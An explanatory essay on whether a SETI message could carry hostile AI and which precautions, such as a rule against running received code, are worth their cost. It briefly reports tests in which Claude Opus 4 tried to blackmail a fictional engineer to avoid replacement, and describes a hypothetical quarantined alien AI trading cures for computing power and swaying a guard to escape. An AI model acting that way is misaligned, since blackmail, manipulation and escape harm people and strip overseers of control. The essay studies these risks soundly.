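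Schneier used the phrase "movie-plot threat" for vivid, very specific scenarios that distract people from more likely ones. Every detail that makes such a story more convincing also makes it less probable. Multiplying the probabilities of its stages is a good way to notice this, though it can go too far. Twelve years after mocking Carrigan's virus, Schneier (2018) responded to Hippke and Learned's paper. In *Malware from Space*, he said that malicious AIs were more likely to enslave us.

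Cooper agrees that AI built by humans is a far more real and immediate risk than alien AI. He cites tests in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. The comparison does not need a precise probability, because human-built AI already exists and researchers can watch it misbehave, whereas an alien AI would first need a sender, a message and a receiver. This is a good reason to put far more effort into the risk from human-built AI, but it does not make the alien risk any smaller.

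Some people see the danger from human-built AI as a reason to take a chance on an alien message. A reader commenting on another posting of *Could a single alien message destroy us* suggested that it might be worth reading a message with only a 10% chance of being unfriendly, because a friendly one could save humanity from other risks. In Turchin's more extreme example, humanity has only a 1% chance of survival, so running an alien program that is equally likely to save or kill everyone makes survival 50 times as likely. But this gain depends on humanity being almost certain to die out anyway. If its chance of survival is 90%, running the same program reduces that to 50%.

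## Which precautions survive the objections?

A precaution can be worth taking against a danger that will probably never arise, if it is cheap enough. Let p be the probability that an alien message causes a catastrophe, L the loss if it does, f the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and C its cost, including any benefits people give up. The precaution is worth taking if

p × L × f > C

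Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, and count each life as worth $10 million. The loss, L, is then $80,000 trillion. In the earlier illustration, the risk is one in 100 million this century before anyone finds a message, and one in 1,000 once people have a readable one. The expected loss is therefore $800 million now and $80 trillion after a detection.

The table applies the rule to three measures that people could adopt before any detection. The shares and costs are illustrations too.

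| Measure | Share of the century's risk removed | Net cost | Worth taking if the risk per century is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written rule against running received code until people have studied it | 10% | $1 million | 1 in 8 billion |
| Postponing SETI for 30 years | 15% | $300 million | 1 in 40 million |
| Secure systems for withholding a message's content and sky position | 10% | $1 billion | 1 in 8 million |

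The written rule costs little because it takes only some meetings and a document, and the 10% accounts for many people ignoring it. Postponing SETI for 30 years would cover 30% of the century, but the table halves this to 15% because other astronomers might still find a signal. The net cost of postponement, taken here as $10 million a year, is the value of the search minus the money SETI would have spent.

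If the risk is one in 100 million, only the written rule is worth adopting. All three precautions are worthwhile on Barnett's estimate, which comes to at least one in 10,000 per century. At the 10⁻¹⁴ suggested by the reader who disagreed with him, even the written rule would be worth only $80. But that risk estimate was poorly supported, and anyone who puts the risk above one in 8 billion should want the rule.

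These thresholds also help assess the argument in a 2012 paper by Alan Penny, which Turchin cites, that there is no reason to stop listening because nobody can determine the risk. *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) applies the same paper to transmitting, which could help or harm humanity on an existential scale, and nobody can tell which until people detect aliens. Penny is right that nobody knows p, but people can often decide without knowing it if they can judge whether it is above or below the threshold. That judgement is fairly easy for the written rule and very hard for postponement, so his advice to keep listening is a reasonable default.

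### Reading a message without running it

Hippke and Learned strongly encourage people to read an incoming message, because they consider the risk very small and the potential benefit very large. People could print simple pictures or plain text and study them on paper, where only the meaning could do harm. For anything more complex, they say, people must destroy the message or take the risk, but people could also keep the recording without running any program it contains. Hippke and Learned show that nobody can be certain a complex message is safe. This means only that precautions can't remove all of the risk, and one that removes a tenth of it may still be worth taking.

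They also advise humans never to transmit code, and to send an encyclopedia, pictures or music in a format that needs no advanced computer. Friendly aliens might reason the same way, so a program in a message would be some evidence that its sender is unfriendly. It would not be strong evidence, because well-meaning senders may also use code, as Fitzpatrick did in CosmicOS.

After a detection, the main drawback of waiting is that it delays any benefits. Garrett suggested to Cooper that aliens might send a large language model that would give humans great insight into their world. Suppose there is a one in 100 chance that a received program is a gift worth $10 trillion a year. Studying it for ten years before running it would cost $1 trillion on average. If the study removes a tenth of the $80 trillion expected loss, it is worth $8 trillion, so people should wait unless the chance of a gift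 is above 8%.

Hippke and Learned's optimism could therefore justify running a program fairly soon, but they give no figures for the possible benefit or harm. Once a message has arrived, the decision depends on how likely this particular program is to be a gift or a trap, not on how rare alien messages are. Siemion, who told io9 that he doubted humanity would blindly follow alien instructions, would presumably expect people to wait anyway. If he is right, the rule adds almost no delay, and it is useful in case he is wrong.

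A compromise would be to run the program in quarantine. Garrett told Cooper that people might study a download on a computer with no external network connections, but that there would probably always be some risk that a very advanced program could make a connection itself. Hippke and Learned worry more about the people in charge. In their scenario, an AI offers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power, and later offers a guard the cure for their dying daughter. The news leaks, and part of the public campaigns for the AI's release.

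They conclude that if there is any chance of escape in each period, the AI will get out eventually. This is true only if people keep running it and the chance does not shrink towards zero. With a 1% chance of escape each year, the chance that it will have escaped is about 10% after ten years and 63% after a century. A short trial is much safer than a permanent one, though ending it would mean switching off an AI that was offering people cures.

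### Could anyone keep the signal secret?

Turchin wants much stronger measures. Only the discoverers and a small group of trustees would know where the signal came from. They would not publish the whole message, give it to other institutions or store it on a computer connected to the internet. If the message turned out to be dangerous, the authorities would forbid anyone to download it again or own equipment that could do so, and a satellite would jam the signal.

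The signal's position in the sky is a more important secret than its content, because anyone who knows the position and frequency can record the content independently. Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, explain that large radio telescopes are expensive because they can point almost anywhere and cover a huge range of frequencies. Receiving one known signal takes only a narrowband receiver and a dish that can follow one point in the sky. They estimate that this would cost between tens of thousands and millions of dollars, and note that many existing satellite dishes would do. Suppression is also unlikely to succeed according to the SETI Institute's *SETI and Policy*, since most nations could probably tune in with modest equipment.

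A small dish can make up for its size by listening for longer if the signal is a steady tone, but averaging a message over time blurs its bits together unless the message repeats. Haramia, a philosopher, was therefore somewhat too optimistic in telling Cooper (2022), in *Would Global Conflict Follow First Contact?*, that people can make do with a smaller telescope this way once they know where to look. A 10-metre dish collects a hundredth of the power that a 100-metre telescope does, so it might have to add up about 100 repeats, which would take a century if each repeat took a year. A government or a large company could combine 100 such dishes and finish in a year, but most amateurs could not. Turchin's concern about private dishes one to three metres wide applies only to very strong signals, as he partly acknowledges.

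But the discoverers would have trouble keeping the position secret, because they need other observatories to confirm the signal. Wright told Cooper that someone could take over an observatory but could not "guard the coordinates and frequency with guns". The coordinates and frequency of BLC1, a false alarm from the direction of Proxima Centauri, reached the press while the signal was still unconfirmed. If such a secret has a 20% chance of leaking each year, it has only an 11% chance of lasting ten years. Secrecy would help only if people used the time to learn how to handle the message.

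Hippke and Learned think people might be able to contain a message that arrived only once and in only one place. However, astronomers are unlikely to have recorded all of a signal that they were not expecting and that never returned, so the easiest message to keep secret probably doesn't include a complete program.

According to Wright and colleagues, governments could hardly restrict equipment for receiving a known signal without crippling ordinary radio astronomy and satellite communications, because the equipment would look the same. A jamming satellite would also reveal to every country that there was a signal worth receiving.

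### Rivalry between states

*On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (Wisian, 2020) summarises a paper about a danger that does not require hostile aliens. Wisian, a geophysicist and retired US Air Force major general, wrote that paper with the anthropologist John Traphagan. He supposes that only about a dozen facilities in the world could communicate with a distant civilisation, far fewer than the number of sites coalition forces attacked in Iraq. A great power might therefore think it could seize the channel and deny it to everyone else, and the result could be a world war over information. Wisian told Cooper that this was possible rather than likely, and that what mattered was whether governments believed a signal was valuable.

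Wisian and Traphagan recommended guarding observatories and their staff. They also wanted binding treaties, which Wisian calls a long shot, and international facilities that would share data with all their partners without interruption. This last proposal is close to what their critics want.

Wright and colleagues reply that a monopoly would require an unlikely combination of conditions. The signal would have to be strong enough to carry a lot of information, but weak enough that only the largest telescopes could receive it. Its content would have to be advanced enough to let one country dominate the rest, but simple enough to use quickly. Medieval scholars, for example, could not have built a nuclear weapon from a textbook. Conversation would also be slow, since even the nearest star is at least eight years away for a message and its reply. Wright and colleagues also argue that guards at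 an observatory might convince outsiders that it had found something, and so cause the conflict they were meant to prevent.

The comparison with medieval scholars works for a textbook but not for a program, because people can run a program without understanding it. Wright and colleagues mention advanced AI as a possible exception, where alien knowledge might give its recipients a large and lasting advantage. They expect humans to develop such technology anyway, and point to ITER, the international fusion project, whose members have agreed to share their results. Their reply to Wisian is therefore weakest for the invited program, although their point about how many people could receive the signal still holds.

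They propose sharing all data openly, and cite the Outer Space Treaty and the Antarctic Treaty as precedents. The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate* (2022) largely agrees, but adds that Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows how irrational states can be. Michael Michaud, who helped write the first SETI protocol and spent three decades in the US Foreign Service, told Cooper that Russia or China might extract whatever was useful before telling anyone. He thought Western intelligence agencies might also hide a discovery to avoid revealing what their equipment could do. Such secrecy would not be a safety precaution, and an agency that hopes to gain from a program is a poor judge of whether to run it.

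Openness gives everyone the program, which matters little in an argument about rivalry but a great deal if the content is hostile. Secrecy reduces the number of people who could run the program, but also the number who could discover what it does. Suppose that secrecy cuts a one in 1,000 risk of extinction by a tenth, which saves 800,000 lives on average. If it also adds a one in 1,000 chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity, that war kills 800,000 people on average, cancelling the benefit. Secrecy would be the better choice if people had specific evidence that a message was hostile, since the risk of extinction would then be much higher. Without such evidence, it is a poor policy, because it probably won't last and could start a war.

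Barnett has proposed a milder precaution, a review of candidate signals before they become public. He also suggested that an academic write a careful paper on the subject, informed by research on dangerous information, in the hope that SETI organisations would improve their rules. A short review would be far less of a burden than permanent secrecy and could fit into the time that astronomers need for confirmation. If the reviewers found a program, they might not be able to keep it from the public, but they could at least publish a warning with it.

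### Postponing the search

Turchin thinks the best protection would be to postpone SETI until humanity has its own strong AI, or at least knows more about whether one is possible. Such an AI could act as an antivirus system if the alien AI did not defeat it. When he wrote the paper, he expected the wait to last a few decades at most. A shorter wait would reduce both the drawbacks and the benefits of postponement, so it would not much change how they compare.

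The physicist Alexander Panov told Turchin that postponing SETI would not work, and that a single international programme would have a better chance of enforcing strict rules. This seems right, because if the most careful astronomers stopped listening, the remaining listeners would include intelligence agencies and enthusiasts who had ignored the request. Turchin also expects ordinary astronomers, rather than SETI researchers, to notice an intergalactic beacon, in which case stopping SETI would not prevent the discovery.

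Postponing SETI could also lead to deaths. Turchin imagines a friendly message warning against a physics experiment that has destroyed other planets. If a message is as likely to save humanity as to destroy it, postponing SETI doesn't improve humanity's chances of survival. Nobody knows which is more likely, and Turchin notes that even a warning might be a trick to deprive humans of a useful technology.

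A commenter in *X-risks of SETI and METI?*, an online discussion, tentatively favoured waiting to search, because humanity can start later but cannot forget that aliens exist once it knows. This is a fair point about permanent beacons, which will still be there in 30 years, but waiting could mean missing a signal that passes the Earth only once.

After a detection, postponement is almost useless, because people already have the message or know where to get it. Despite his concern about war, Wisian told Cooper that he strongly favoured continuing all types of SETI. Garrett called the worry about hostile messages "legitimate" when Cooper asked, and Cooper added that this does not mean it should override everything else. Neither offers a calculation, but on the figures above, the rule also favours continuing the search unless the risk is more than one in 40 million per century.

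### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Turchin's case for precautions depends on how large the loss could be, however small the risk. The usual objection to this kind of reasoning is Pascal's mugging. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more money. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. However unlikely Pascal thinks the mugger is to keep his promise, some offer is large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

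The decision rule has the same weakness, because L can grow without limit. Suppose extinction would also prevent a million times as many lives as there are people alive today. Postponing SETI would then be worthwhile even at a risk of one in 40 trillion per century. Somebody could use the same method to justify closing every radio telescope on Earth.

One way to answer the mugger is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million, but this overlooks how small risks add up. A thousand dangers that each had a one in two million chance of destroying humanity would together pose a risk of about one in 2,000, and we would ignore all of them.

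A better answer is that the money has other uses. If future lives make extinction a million times worse, they also make preventing it in other ways a million times more valuable. In the example above, postponing SETI costs $300 million and lowers the chance of extinction by 1.5 in a billion. If spending the same money on another danger would lower it by one in ten million, that would do nearly 70 times as much good, however many future people one counts. The written rule is still worthwhile by this comparison, because it lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion for $1 million, three times as much per dollar as spending on the other danger.

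The mugger's argument also works only if Pascal ignores equally unlikely outcomes on the other side. An alien message might save humanity, so a tiny chance of disaster is not enough to justify giving up the search. This objection is harder to use against the written rule, because people who study a message before running it still have the message. They would lose by waiting only if humanity needed help urgently.

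The Pascal's mugging objection mostly stops applying once a message has arrived. A one in 1,000 chance of extinction is large enough to take seriously, even without counting future generations. The message also gives its senders a means of doing harm, though they may not intend any.

### What the 2026 Declaration requires

The principles astronomers have adopted for handling a detection favour openness. Under Principle 3 of the International Academy of Astronautics' 2026 Declaration, discoverers who have confirmed a signal should promptly report it to the public, the scientific community and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Their peer-reviewed report should include the underlying data and "any detected information content". Principle 4 calls for "safe, reliable, and resilient handling of data" and for copies in at least two places, in a form other scientists can use. Under Principle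 7, nobody should reply before international consultations have taken place.

None of the principles deals with hostile content. Principle 5 mentions "precautionary protocols" without defining them. The phrase comes directly after "tamper-proof records" in a sentence about protecting the evidence of a detection, so the protocols are probably meant to stop people from tampering with the data, not to protect them from its content. The same principle calls for international agreement to protect the signal's frequencies from interference, the opposite of what Turchin's jamming satellite would do.

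Garrett, who led the revision, told Cooper that the new principles do not explicitly address the risk but that their archiving instructions reduce it somewhat. That reading is generous, because good archiving protects a message from loss or alteration but also creates more copies of it.

The omission may not reflect much debate. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) said in a press release that more than 350 researchers and practitioners were involved in the update. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* reports that over 350 people were invited to comment on the August 2025 draft, and 30 responded.

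The Declaration does leave time for a review. Discoverers need not disclose their checks until they have confirmed the signal, and Garrett (2026), in *Scientists Just Updated the Rules for What Happens When We Find Aliens*, expects a detection to begin as a faint anomaly and to need slow, painstaking verification. During that time, specialists could look for anything resembling instructions or a program. The academy also plans a permanent sub-committee to advise after a detection, with members from science, ethics, law, the social sciences and communications. Computer security is not on the list but could easily be added.

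The academy still has to write the best-practice guidelines and code of conduct that will supplement the Declaration. Either could include a rule against running any program from a message until specialists have studied it. The rule would be voluntary, like the rest of the Declaration, and would not stop a company or an intelligence agency. But it would reach the astronomers who are likely to have the first copy, and they could follow it and still publish everything they found.
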